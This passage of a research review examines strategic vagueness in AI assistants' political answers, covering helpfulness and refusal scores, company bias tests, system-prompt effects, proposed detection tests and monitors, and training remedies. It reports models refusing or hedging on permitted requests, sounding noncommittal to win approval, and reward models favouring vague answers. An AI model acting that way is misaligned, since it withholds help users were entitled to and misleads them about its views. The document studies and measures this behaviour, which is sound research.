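The score combines several kinds of unhelpful reply, so it doesn't distinguish possible strategic vagueness from open refusal. If the three grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model could score 50% by hedging every reply a little, or by answering half the requests fully and refusing the rest.

The requests also ask for one side of the argument. Someone who asks for the case against gun control and gets both sides hasn't received the help they wanted, though they may still have learned a lot. A balanced reply would be more appropriate for a question such as "Should our city introduce rent control?" The scores therefore measure how willingly models argue a side on request more than how they answer people who want advice.

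The wording of the request also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% when the request began "Argue that", but 38.4% when it said "Tell me how" good or bad something is, followed by "Don't hold back!" This 51-point gap is larger than any gap between two OpenAI releases in the table. Claude may have treated the first request as a writing exercise and the second as a demand for its own opinion.

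The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5, the judge used for the table, gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 64.3%, while a DeepSeek model gave it 45.1%. But all four judges that Phan and colleagues tried ranked Claude as the least helpful of the six leading models, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores.

### How noncommittal are current assistants?

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can be noncommittal while almost never refusing. Ahead of Sweden's September 2026 election, the researchers asked six models to write about 107 policy proposals. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each request came in three versions, which called the proposal a good idea, called it a bad idea, or did neither. Another AI model then sorted the resulting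 texts, about 148,000 in all, by how far they supported or opposed the proposal.

The first two columns of figures cover requests that expressed no opinion. They show for how many of the 107 proposals a model wrote mostly neutral texts, and for how many it wrote mostly texts that gave only arguments in favour. The last column covers all three versions of the requests.

| Model | Mostly neutral or ambivalent | Mostly one-sided support | Refusals |
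|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 0.6% |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 0.9% |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 2.9% |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 0.7% |

GPT was by far the most neutral model and had one of the lowest refusal rates, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of its noncommittal texts. Users could override this default neutrality through the wording of their request. GPT argued for a proposal in 83.3% of texts when the request called it a good idea, and against it in 98.0% when the request called it a bad one.

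Even the requests that stated no opinion could be leading. One asked for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites the writer to support adoption. Such wording may help explain why no model mostly opposed any of the proposals, and it makes GPT's neutrality more striking.

The study can't show whether GPT was balanced or vague, because the neutral category includes balanced, descriptive and unclear texts. Bruinsma and colleagues also had not finished checking the labels against human judgments.

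In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT took a position far more often than Grok, the reverse of the Swedish result. The users in those conversations asked for an opinion and pressed for an answer, while the Swedish requests were for pieces of writing. How often a model takes a position can therefore depend on the task, and a change between releases on one task may not appear on the other.

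An average political position is even less informative. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about the Swedish study, says the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics. But a model that strongly supported a proposal in half its texts and strongly opposed it in the other half would have the same average as one that was always neutral.

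*Clash of Languages* found a more specific pattern, in which 11 models from early 2026 hedged more when arguing against something than when arguing for it. The models wrote passages for and against 14 topics in 16 languages, and an AI judge rated the hedging in matched pairs on a five-point scale. The gap averaged 0.43 points. It appeared in every language, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 points, and was larger than average in English. Refusals were rare, at about 1% of all passages, but models refused to argue against something 2.86 times as often as to argue for it. Three models accounted for most of these refusals.

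In the Swedish results, by contrast, all six models followed instructions to oppose a proposal more reliably than instructions to support one. The difference may come from the topics. *Clash of Languages* asked for arguments against things like "democratic governance" and "medical services", which few people oppose. The Swedish requests covered disputed proposals, some of them harsh, such as imprisoning children. Models may be guarded about views that sound harmful or unpopular, whether those views support or oppose a proposal.

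Evenly divided raters would be unlikely to cause such lopsided hedging, because a one-sided passage in either direction would displease half of them. It could come from raters who mostly agreed, company rules, or the text that models learn from. No single company's rules can be responsible, since the 11 models came from nine developers in five countries.

### Vague replies can pass a neutrality test

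Anthropic and OpenAI test their models for political bias, and their tests give some information about refusals. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. An AI grader records whether the model helps both sides equally, whether it mentions opposing views, and whether it refuses.

| Model | Replies that refused | Replies that included opposing views |
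|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.5% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. The last row is from Phan and colleagues, who used Anthropic's requests and grading instructions. Because the set-ups differed, small changes in the table may not be real. Refusals more than tripled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 refused about as rarely as the older models. In the same test, other companies' models had refusal rates ranging from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3.

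A vague reply isn't a refusal, and a grader may also pass it as even-handed. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same replies, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, an appendix to the main report, says that the Claude grader failed these pairs. The choice of grader could therefore determine whether a company notices that its assistant has become vague. A company that used a lenient grader in training would reward replies like the vague answer on rent control.

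OpenAI's test has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from different political perspectives. An AI grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user hasn't asked for that
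- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The vague answer on rent control has none of the first four faults, and a grader might not count it as a refusal. OpenAI found that refusals were rare and that GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. GPT-5 was almost as helpful as o3 in the comparison by Phan and colleagues, so it apparently did not reduce bias by becoming evasive. Helpfulness fell later, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

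Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had to rely on memory. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. It also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. These results give no sign that the model was becoming more cautious in general, though they don't measure vagueness about politics.

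### Company rules can make an assistant more guarded

The clearest evidence about causes comes from Phan and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without a version of Anthropic's system prompt telling it to be even-handed. Anthropic includes the prompt when people use Claude on its website, but not when software developers connect to the model directly.

The prompt reduced helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4% and raised even treatment from 39.3% to 50.8%. Many replies dropped from fully to partially helpful in the judge's grading. User ratings can't explain the difference, because the model was the same in both tests. The drop in helpfulness is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the last five Claude releases in the comparison. Someone who used the website before and after Anthropic introduced such a prompt could easily conclude that training had made Claude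 vaguer.

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten the prompt to include guidelines such as avoiding unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric. Since early 2024, the company has also trained similar rules into its models by rewarding answers that match written descriptions of their character. Under one description, the model should discuss different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Under another, nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal.

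This training could make a model noncommittal even without user feedback. But Claude's helpfulness score rose 40 points between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.7, while Anthropic was using descriptions like these. Rules against taking sides don't have to make a model worse at arguing a case when asked to.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar published aims for political answers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
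| The assistant's own opinions | It should not volunteer them | Presenting political opinions as its own counts as bias |
| Balance | It should give several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus | It should cover the legitimate perspectives unless the user asks for one side |
| Requests for one side | It should make the best case for most viewpoints | It may give a one-sided explanation if the user asks for one |
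| Avoiding the question | The constitution condemns deliberate vagueness, and the political test counts refusals | Refusing without a valid reason counts as bias |

GPT-5.5's behaviour fits OpenAI's rules. Phan and colleagues told models to write texts that seemed neutral but secretly favoured the left or the right. In more than half of cases, GPT-5.5's left-wing and right-wing versions were barely distinguishable, compared with fewer than 3% for the Claude, Gemini and Grok models they tested. In the Swedish study, GPT had readily argued for one side when openly asked to.

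Neither company's rules require vague answers. They rule out some clear answers to "Should our city introduce rent control?", but they allow the calibrated answer and the balanced one. These rules could therefore explain why an assistant doesn't take a side without explaining why its answer contains so little information.

User feedback may have more influence on that second choice. Once a rule has excluded "yes" and "no", training favours whichever noncommittal answer raters like best, whether it is detailed or vague.

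The rules may also be partly about approval. One of Anthropic's descriptions, written in the model's voice, includes the aim "to come across as thoughtful and fair to everyone I interact with," which a candidate might share. An assistant that became vague by following such a rule could still be strategically vague, even though the company chose the aim and no user had rated anything.

### Governments, reputations and lawsuits

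Companies also have to consider governments. A July 2025 executive order told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't cover the assistants the public uses, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make all its models look neutral. Under the order, models should also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A calibrated answer would meet both demands better than a vague one, though a vague answer might be less likely to attract a complaint.

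The order can't be the origin of Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic began training models on its character descriptions more than a year earlier and had reported on the political bias of each new model since February 2025. The timing fits OpenAI's scores better, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out after the order and were less helpful than GPT-5. But GPT-5.5 regained most of the loss, so if government pressure caused the fall, the effect was mostly temporary. OpenAI also published its own test of political bias between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the fall came from the company's priorities and how much from the government's.

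State pressure may affect which political requests a model refuses more than how many it refuses. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares models from Chinese and American developers. The Chinese models' refusals depended on the domestic political context, including where the political activity in a request would take place. But as a group, these models were not distinctively likely to refuse political requests overall. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the developers might explain the results. Government disapproval could lead a model to avoid a subject even if its users wanted a clear answer.

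Companies' concern for their reputations is another possible cause of vagueness. In the Chalmers press release, Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, says most of the companies seem to want "fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". Grok is the exception, which Johansson links to Elon Musk saying he wants a model closer to his own views. This is an outside researcher's interpretation, but it fits the large differences between companies. If user ratings were the main influence, assistants with millions of users across the political spectrum should be more alike.

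Companies also want to avoid lawsuits. Phan and colleagues mention defamation and discrimination as legal risks of what a model writes. Their test may pick up this caution, because it asks models to say how bad particular people are, including living politicians and broadcasters. Researchers could compare the scores for living people and for ideas such as regulation and deregulation. If fear of defamation claims caused the falls in helpfulness, criticism of living people should have become much more guarded while criticism of ideas changed little.

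### How to isolate the effect of user feedback

Companies usually change several of these influences at once. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 towards the values in its constitution and also pays workers to choose between its models' answers. Timoneda notes that developers reveal too little for outsiders to tell which part of the process caused a behaviour. Even the April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined user feedback with other changes.

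The system-prompt test changed the written instructions and held training fixed. A test of user feedback would need to vary the training instead. A developer would train two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one on users' real ratings and the other on the same ratings randomly reassigned among the answers. The second copy is needed because extra training can change a model whatever the ratings reward. The system prompt, the written rules and the AI judges would stay the same for both copies.

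Both copies would then answer the same questions. Each question should be asked in many wordings, because *Clash of Languages* found that the wording of a request had a larger effect than the model, language or topic on where a model's neutral texts fell. The scoring would have to separate vague answers from balanced and calibrated ones. Otherwise, a rise in detailed, balanced answers could be mistaken for evidence for the hypothesis.

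The developer could also repeat the test without the rule against taking sides, to see whether rules and feedback reinforce each other. The table shows one possible result, with invented figures for the share of vague answers.

| | No rule against taking sides | Rule against taking sides |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ratings | 10% | 25% |
| Real user ratings | 20% | 55% |

In this example, the rule alone adds 15 percentage points and feedback alone adds 10, but together they add 45. Feedback has a much larger effect once the rule excludes clear answers, because raters who would have chosen "yes" or "no" now choose between noncommittal replies. A company that tested feedback only with its rules turned off would underestimate the problem. If the two figures in each column were about the same, user feedback would not be the cause.

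Researchers could also test this by varying how much weight user ratings get in training. If the ratings cause vagueness, doubling their weight should make vague answers more common, unless almost all answers are already vague.

Researchers without access to a company's training can look at which topics its assistant becomes vaguer about. A political rule should have most effect on the subjects it names, such as abortion and gun control, whether or not a particular group of users disagrees about them. User feedback should have most effect wherever users disagree, including on subjects that a political rule is unlikely to mention, such as whether parents should let a baby cry at night or whether colleagues should discuss their pay. If successive releases became vaguer about those questions too, but still gave clear answers where users agree, user feedback would be a more likely cause than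 political rules.

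## How can strategic vagueness be told apart from honest uncertainty?

Researchers can judge how much an answer leaves unclear by reading it, but to find out why it is unclear, they have to compare answers given under different conditions. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) defines strategic vagueness by both its language and its purpose, as ambiguous or overly cautious language about complex or controversial questions that is meant to "preserve plausible deniability" and avoid accountability.

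### Counting hedges

The simplest measure, used by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, is the number of words expressing confidence, such as "clearly" and "definitely", minus the number expressing doubt, such as "seems" and "perhaps", per 100 words. None of the paper's eight example words appears in any of the four answers about rent control, so all four would score zero on those words alone.

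A longer list of hedges can make the calibrated answer look vaguer than the vague one. If we count "probably", "less sure", "may" and "in some situations", the calibrated answer has three hedges in 52 words (5.8 per 100 words) and the vague one has two in 38 (5.3 per 100 words).

A text can also avoid a question without any hedges. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rewrite political parties' clear policy statements so that nobody could tell where each party stood. The model had to sound confident and could not say that the party was undecided. Each rewrite used one of five methods, which the table illustrates with rent control.

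| Method | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Call the issue a priority without saying what follows | "Fair rents are a top priority, and the city's policy must reflect that." |
| Demand good procedure without backing or opposing the policy | "Any rent policy needs an independent audit and flawless administration." |
| Set serious risks against an undeniable need | "Rent limits carry grave risks, and tenants urgently need relief." |
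| Describe a balance between two values | "Housing policy must balance stability for tenants with growth for the city." |
| Add a condition that nobody can measure | "The city should cap rents only if this places no unfair burden on anyone." |

None of these examples contains "may", "some argue" or "it depends". Peters and colleagues used the methods on party statements, not on assistants' answers, so their study doesn't show how often assistants write this way. But a developer could use the same methods to write test cases for a detector.

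### Checking hedges against the evidence

A hedge is honest if the evidence supports it. Peters and colleagues gave three models a party's statement and asked for the party's position. To pass, a model had to commit to an answer if the statement was clear and hedge if it was vague or contradictory. "The party seems to support this" could therefore pass for a vague statement but fail for a clear one.

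The models' main fault was expressing too little uncertainty. In the German half of the study, 39% of answers about vague statements did not mention that the statement left the party's position open. Three AI judges scored the answers, and nobody checked their scores against human judgments.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, apply a similar rule to academic writing. They asked 12 models to rewrite paragraphs from papers that predate ChatGPT. An AI then counted the qualifications that had no support in the material each model had received, leaving out limitations already in the source.

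If the study counts are the source, the hedges in the calibrated answer on rent control would pass this measure, and at least one hedge in the vague answer would fail it. Even the calibrated answer's doubt about the size of the effects is fair, because the counts cover only the direction of the effects.

When there is no source to check an answer against, a judge can score its evidence and hedging separately, as the judge in *Clash of Languages* did. That paper's instructions describe strong evidence as "specific and not vague". A calibrated answer would score high on both hedging and evidence, while a vague one would score high only on hedging.

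### Was the question answered?

Another approach is to ask a judge whether a reply answers the question. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for programs that do this with interviews of four US presidents. The programs sorted replies into three categories (clear reply, ambivalent reply and clear non-reply) and into nine finer types, such as "general", "partial" and "declining".

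Vague answers count as ambivalent replies, the category that people find hardest to recognise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators' agreement was 0.97 when they separated clear replies from clear non-replies. It was 0.71 when they separated ambivalent replies from clear ones, and 0.65 when they separated ambivalent replies from non-replies.

The best program scored 0.89 out of 1 on the three categories, but the best score on the nine types was 0.68. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports a median score of 0.72 on the three categories. The winner first identified how a reply avoided the question, then used that to choose the broader category. Judges of assistants' answers might also do better if they had to name the type of evasion.

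Such a program should recognise the clear answer on rent control. It would probably classify the other three as ambivalent, labelling the calibrated one "partial" and the remaining two "general". It would identify the noncommittal answers but not show which of them was empty.

### What did readers understand?

*Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (Sharma and Bhatt, 2026) measures the ambiguity of 5,000 social media posts by US politicians by how much readers disagree about them. Coders labelled each post's type, partisan slant and intended audience, and a post's score is the share of coders who chose the most common label. Agreement about the audience was 1.79 percentage points lower for posts about constituency matters than for posts attacking opponents. Coders had no more trouble than usual labelling the type and slant of the constituency posts, so a text can be clear in one respect and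 ambiguous in another.

The method is more useful than these results. Only 159 posts had two or more judgments, and a single judgment counted as full agreement. Coders may also have disagreed because they lacked context, not because a politician was being strategically vague.

To apply the method to assistants, researchers could show an answer to ten people and ask, "According to this, does rent control reduce construction?" Nearly everyone should say yes after reading the calibrated answer. After reading the vague answer, perhaps four would take "cause problems" to mean yes and six would say they can't tell, for a score of 0.6. But if all ten said they couldn't tell, the score would be 1, the same as for a perfectly clear answer, so researchers should report the share of "can't tell" responses separately.

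The table shows how the four answers would probably fare. Only the first row is an actual count.

| Measure | Clear | Calibrated | Balanced | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 0 | 5.8 | 0 | 5.3 |
| Hedges that the evidence doesn't support | None | None | None | At least one |
| Whether it answers the question | Clear reply | Ambivalent | Ambivalent | Ambivalent |
| What readers understand | They agree on the recommendation | They agree on the effects | They agree on who wants what | They disagree, or agree that it says little |

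### Separating tone from content

Tactful wording can distort these measures. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, a model took comments telling people they had been in the wrong and reworded them to sound more open to the other person's view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the new versions scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy. Readers preferred the new versions, so training a model to avoid tactful wording would remove something people value.

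The paper measures deference by comparing a model's verdicts, regardless of tone. The model judges the same dispute twice, once as told by the user and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means that, on balance, the model blames the user equally in both versions, and a higher score means it blames the user less when the user tells the story. Three leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so the instruction changed its judgments as well as its tone.

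Researchers could test for vagueness in the same way, by listing the claims in a blunt answer and checking whether they are still in a tactful one. The tactful answer can add "I can see why rising rents worry you" without losing any claims, but if it also changes "probably reduces construction" to "may affect housing", it loses the claim that construction will probably fall.

### Same evidence, different controversy

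If an answer turns out to be vague, the next step is to change something that affects approval but not the evidence. One proposal is to hold the evidence constant and vary how controversial the subject is:

1. Write a fact sheet on a disputed subject, such as "56 of 65 studies find that rent control lowers rents in the homes it covers."
2. Write a matching sheet on a dull subject, such as "56 of 65 studies find that this mulch raises tomato yields."
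3. Ask the model, many times for each sheet, whether the measure has that effect.
4. Compare the number of hedges that the sheet doesn't support.

If a model makes more unsupported hedges about rent control than about gardening, that would suggest that controversy is responsible. But the model might honestly trust housing studies less than garden trials, so researchers should also ask it, in a separate conversation, how likely each claim is to be true. If it gives both claims the same probability but hedges more about rent control, uncertainty is a poor explanation. Researchers should also test some disputed subjects that company rules about politics are unlikely to cover.

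*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) comes close to this test. Models asked for a yes or a no nearly always gave one, but they tended to avoid doing so on abortion and LGBT rights. Those subjects are more controversial than mathematics, for example, but they also differ in the kind of evidence available, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of controversy.

### Stated doubt and accuracy

Researchers can also check whether a model hedges more where it is wrong more often. *Wrong with Confidence* did this for factual questions in general and found that hedged answers were wrong more often. To look for strategic vagueness, researchers could group the questions by how controversial they are.

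Suppose an assistant gets about 10% of its answers wrong on both plumbing and housing policy. It hedges 12% of its plumbing answers, and 40% of those hedged answers are wrong. It hedges 40% of its housing policy answers, but only 10% of those are wrong, the same rate as for its unhedged answers. Users can therefore use the hedges to spot likely errors on plumbing but not on housing policy. The assistant's error rate also doesn't explain why it hedges so much more often on housing policy.

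This test only works for claims that somebody can check, so it can't cover whether a city should adopt rent control.

### One-sided and mixed audiences

A third test changes only the audience, asking for advice on rent control for a tenants' association, a landlords' association, and a meeting of both. An assistant that avoids displeasing people should be vaguest with the mixed audience. As in Timoneda's conversations, the scoring should separate whether the model takes a position from which one it takes. It should also record how much information the answer contains, since there are good reasons to give a mixed audience a balanced answer.

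This test is only a proposal for politics, but Liao and colleagues ran a version of it on academic writing. They gave models the same paragraphs with different requests. When asked only to polish a paragraph, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. They added more when the paragraph had to survive peer review, and most when the request mentioned the concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. A request to maximise the chance of acceptance had much less effect. The models apparently responded more to the prospect of criticism than to the goal of approval.

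Much of the increase didn't depend on a reviewer. When asked only for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many unsupported qualifications as they did for peer review, and GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many.

Some of the caution was justified. GPT-6 Astra sometimes withdrew the authors' claims, and two PhD students who checked the full papers found that most of those claims were overstated. But most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant. Anticipating a critic can therefore make a model both more accurate and more evasive.

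Models don't always soften their answers for an unsympathetic audience. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), no model shifted towards false balance when users were sceptical about science, and a Llama model stated the scientific consensus more firmly. A judge using a five-point scale found almost no change, but another judge that compared Llama's answers side by side rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs. Side-by-side comparisons may therefore reveal changes that such a scale would miss.

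### Clear and vague versions of the same answer

The last test examines the training signal directly. A researcher writes clear and vague versions of the same answer, of similar length, and scores both with a reward model.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran this test on 100 questions about language-technology research. An AI model wrote both versions, and three people compared each pair. Four open reward models chose the vague version far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. Three commercial models acting as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. Liao and colleagues found a similar split between AI reviewers, which gave higher scores to the heavily qualified paragraphs, and people in a small study, who found them harder to read.

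These reward models may have learned to give higher scores to answers that cover many points, since the vague versions made many broad claims. That would make assistants vaguer even if raters never disagreed. To isolate the effect of disagreement, researchers could compare reward models trained on tenants' ratings, on landlords' ratings and on both, which would take less compute than training assistants.

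| Test | Sign of strategic vagueness | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, different controversy | More unsupported hedges on the disputed subject | Proposal |
| Stated doubt and accuracy | More hedges on disputed subjects, but no more errors | Run on factual questions in general |
| One-sided and mixed audiences | The vaguest answers go to the mixed audience | Proposal for politics; run with different requests for academic writing |
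| Clear and vague versions | The reward model prefers the vague version | Run on science questions; proposal for political ones |

### Most alarms may be false

Even a good detector will be wrong most of the time if strategic vagueness is rare. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's answers are strategically vague, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 answers, it will correctly flag 180 of the 200 vague ones and wrongly flag 490 of the other 9,800. The share of its flags that are right is

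$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 27\%$$

On a test set where half the answers were strategically vague, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Srivastav and colleagues found that, in general, detectors of hidden intentions in AI answers may seem accurate on balanced test sets but become unreliable when real cases are rare, unless they almost never flag an innocent answer.

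If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of honest answers, 65% of its flags would be correct. Alternatively, both detectors could have the original error rates, with the second checking only the answers flagged by the first. Then 87% of the answers flagged by both would be correctly flagged, if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated. Two AI judges are likely to share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

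A detector that is unreliable on single answers can still estimate how common vagueness is. In the example, it flags 6.7% of all answers. If strategic vagueness doubled to 4%, it would flag 8.4%. Now suppose strategic vagueness stays at 2%, but a new release writes more honest caveats and the detector wrongly flags 7% of the answers that aren't strategically vague. It would then flag 8.7% of all answers. Researchers therefore need to measure the detector's error rates again for every release.

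### A monitor for drift

A programme to track vagueness across releases would need several safeguards.

- Fixed and fresh questions. A fixed set allows direct comparisons, but developers may end up training on it. Each round should add new questions of the same kind, on both disputed and dull subjects. If a release looks clearer only on the fixed set, it has probably seen those questions before.
- Repeated samples. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to judge the same personal disputes several times, and the models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases. The format of the request mattered more, with verdicts matching only 67.6% of the time between structured formats. The monitor should use several formats and keep them the same for every release.
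- Several judges. They should come from different developers and score each answer more than once. When Peters and colleagues repeated some of their judgments, one judge's verdicts varied 1.3% of the time and another's 9.2%. If a judge model is replaced, the new one should score the old answers too.
- Human checks. People should read a sample of answers without knowing which release wrote them. In the example above, the detector misses only 20 vague answers among 9,330 that it doesn't flag, so reading 500 of those at random would turn up about one. It is more efficient to plant vague answers and count how many the detector finds. In a similar check, the coder that Liao and colleagues used found 97% of planted qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of other sentences.
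- Access to old models. Saved answers can be scored again, but they can't show how an old release would have answered a new question. Developers would have to keep retired models available to researchers. Anybody can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights.
- A record of settings. In passages analysing results, unsupported qualifications rose from 0.04 per 100 words with GPT-4o to 1.30 with GPT-6 Astra, in contrast to the ups and downs in helpfulness on political requests. But Liao and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 and later versions with high reasoning effort, so the setting may explain part of the rise. A change in a company's system prompt could mislead a monitor in the same way.

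Researchers would also need about 3,800 answers from each release for the monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in strategic vagueness from 2% to 4%. This assumes the detector in the example and the usual 5% significance level. Repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they would add less information than answers to different questions.

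## What makes assistants clearer without making them partisan?

Developers could make a vague assistant clearer by training it to commit to positions, but it might then mostly take one side's positions. Phan and colleagues designed Political Consistency Training to avoid both vagueness and partisanship. Developers could also penalise hedges, reward answers that cover more views, let users ask for a verdict, or change the questions that raters answer.

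### Rewarding balance and substance together

Political Consistency Training starts from about 500 political topics on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the 1,000 training requests ask for one side of an argument. An AI model writes these in matched sets of four. Two ask how good and how bad a left-wing position is, and two ask the same about a right-wing one. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 5 for helpfulness. Only a 4 or a 5 earns a positive reward, and both scores require specific evidence, such as dates, statistics or court cases. An answer that presents both sides equally loses reward, because the user asked for one of them.

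The other half are open requests, such as "Tell me about rent control." For each topic, a model writes two reference answers in advance, one as a secret left-wing activist trying to seem neutral and the other as a secret right-wing activist doing the same. A separate judge places the assistant's answer on a five-point scale between them. It also marks the answer's substance:

- 0 if the answer is very short, generic or purely descriptive
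- 1 if it has details and evidence but ends with an empty conclusion, such as "the debate continues"
- 2 if it has specific evidence and reaches a real conclusion, which can be a qualified one.

Both marks convert into points, and the reward is one multiplied by the other.

| Answer to an open request | Points for balance | Points for substance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced but empty | 4 | 0 | 0 |
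| Strongly one-sided, with evidence and a conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, with evidence but an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Slightly one-sided, with evidence and a conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, with evidence and a conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |

An empty answer scores zero, however balanced it is. If the researchers had added the points instead, a balanced but empty answer would have scored 4, the same as a strongly one-sided answer with evidence.

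Fence-sitting still scores slightly higher than strong partisanship. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same request and favours those that score above average. A model that wrote only fence-sitting and strongly partisan answers would therefore learn to sit on the fence.

According to Phan and colleagues, a model trained only for balance learns to hedge, refuse and present both sides without answering, while one trained only for helpfulness adopts the slant of the request. They support this by comparing models' scores for even treatment and helpfulness. A model that scores well on one doesn't always score well on the other, as with Claude 3 Opus. Training two copies of the same model, each on only one of the rewards, would provide stronger evidence.

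### What the training changed

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and tested it on their own 50 pairs of topics and on Anthropic's paired requests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Even treatment | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Helped both sides alike (Anthropic's requests) | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals (Anthropic's requests) | 4% | 0% |
| Replies with opposing views (Anthropic's requests) | 39% | 43% |

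The trained model scored higher than every other model in the study on even treatment and helpfulness. GPT-5.5, which played no part in the training, gave these scores, and three other judges also rated the trained model above the six leading models on both. Its helpfulness also depended less on how requests were worded, ranging from 92.0% to 96.5% across five wordings, compared with 33.4% to 69.1% before training.

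The model mentioned opposing views slightly more often than before, so it did not become clearer by ignoring the other side. It also moved towards the centre when it had to choose between policy proposals. On a scale where Joe Biden's estimated position is -9.4 and Mitt Romney's is 9.5, the model went from -8.1 to -5.0.

Instructions alone achieved less. Anthropic's even-handedness prompt made Claude Opus 4.7 more even-handed but less helpful, and the average of the two scores stayed at about 52%. Part of the drop in helpfulness may come from the scoring, because the prompt tells Claude to end one-sided content with opposing perspectives, and the judge marks down answers that discuss them at length.

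A lot of bias remained after the training. The judge found some asymmetry in at least 39% of the pairs, assuming the three grades for even treatment count as 0%, 50% and 100%.

"Balanced" also means halfway between two answers that an AI model wrote. If the left-wing reference answer were milder than the right-wing one, the midpoint would lean right, and the assistant would learn to do the same. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that even a true midpoint may not be what most people think. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and make recommendations.

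The topics came from American and Western politics, and the method covers only single replies. AI judges gave all the scores, so it is unclear whether users would find the answers fair. The results also don't show whether the hedging would return if a developer added users' ratings to the reward.

### Penalising hedges

A cruder remedy is to charge the model for each hedge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this for a model that describes images. A judge scores each caption by checking its claims against the image. A program then counts phrases such as "possibly", "seems" and "hard to tell", and changes the reward, $R$, to

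$$R \times e^{-0.1 \times \max(0,\; n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

where $n$ is the number of hedges and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed for free, which is one for every full 90 words. A 200-word caption gets two free hedges. One more would cut its reward by 10%, two more by 18%, and five more by 39%.

Models trained with the penalty hedged about half as much as those without it (0.89 versus 1.75 hedges per 100 words), but they were not clearly more accurate. On 160 images with human-written captions, invented details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a larger set of images, captions had 0.68 more errors than the reference captions with the penalty, compared with 0.52 more without it.

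On rent control, the same formula would penalize the calibrated answer at least as much as the vague one. The calibrated answer would lose 18% of its reward because it uses "probably" twice and is too short to be allowed one hedge without penalty. The vague answer would lose 10% for "may", or 18% if the program also counted the "about" in "feel strongly about". The clear answer would lose nothing. A model could avoid the penalty by deleting both uses of "probably" from the calibrated answer, but that would turn two honest claims into overstatements.

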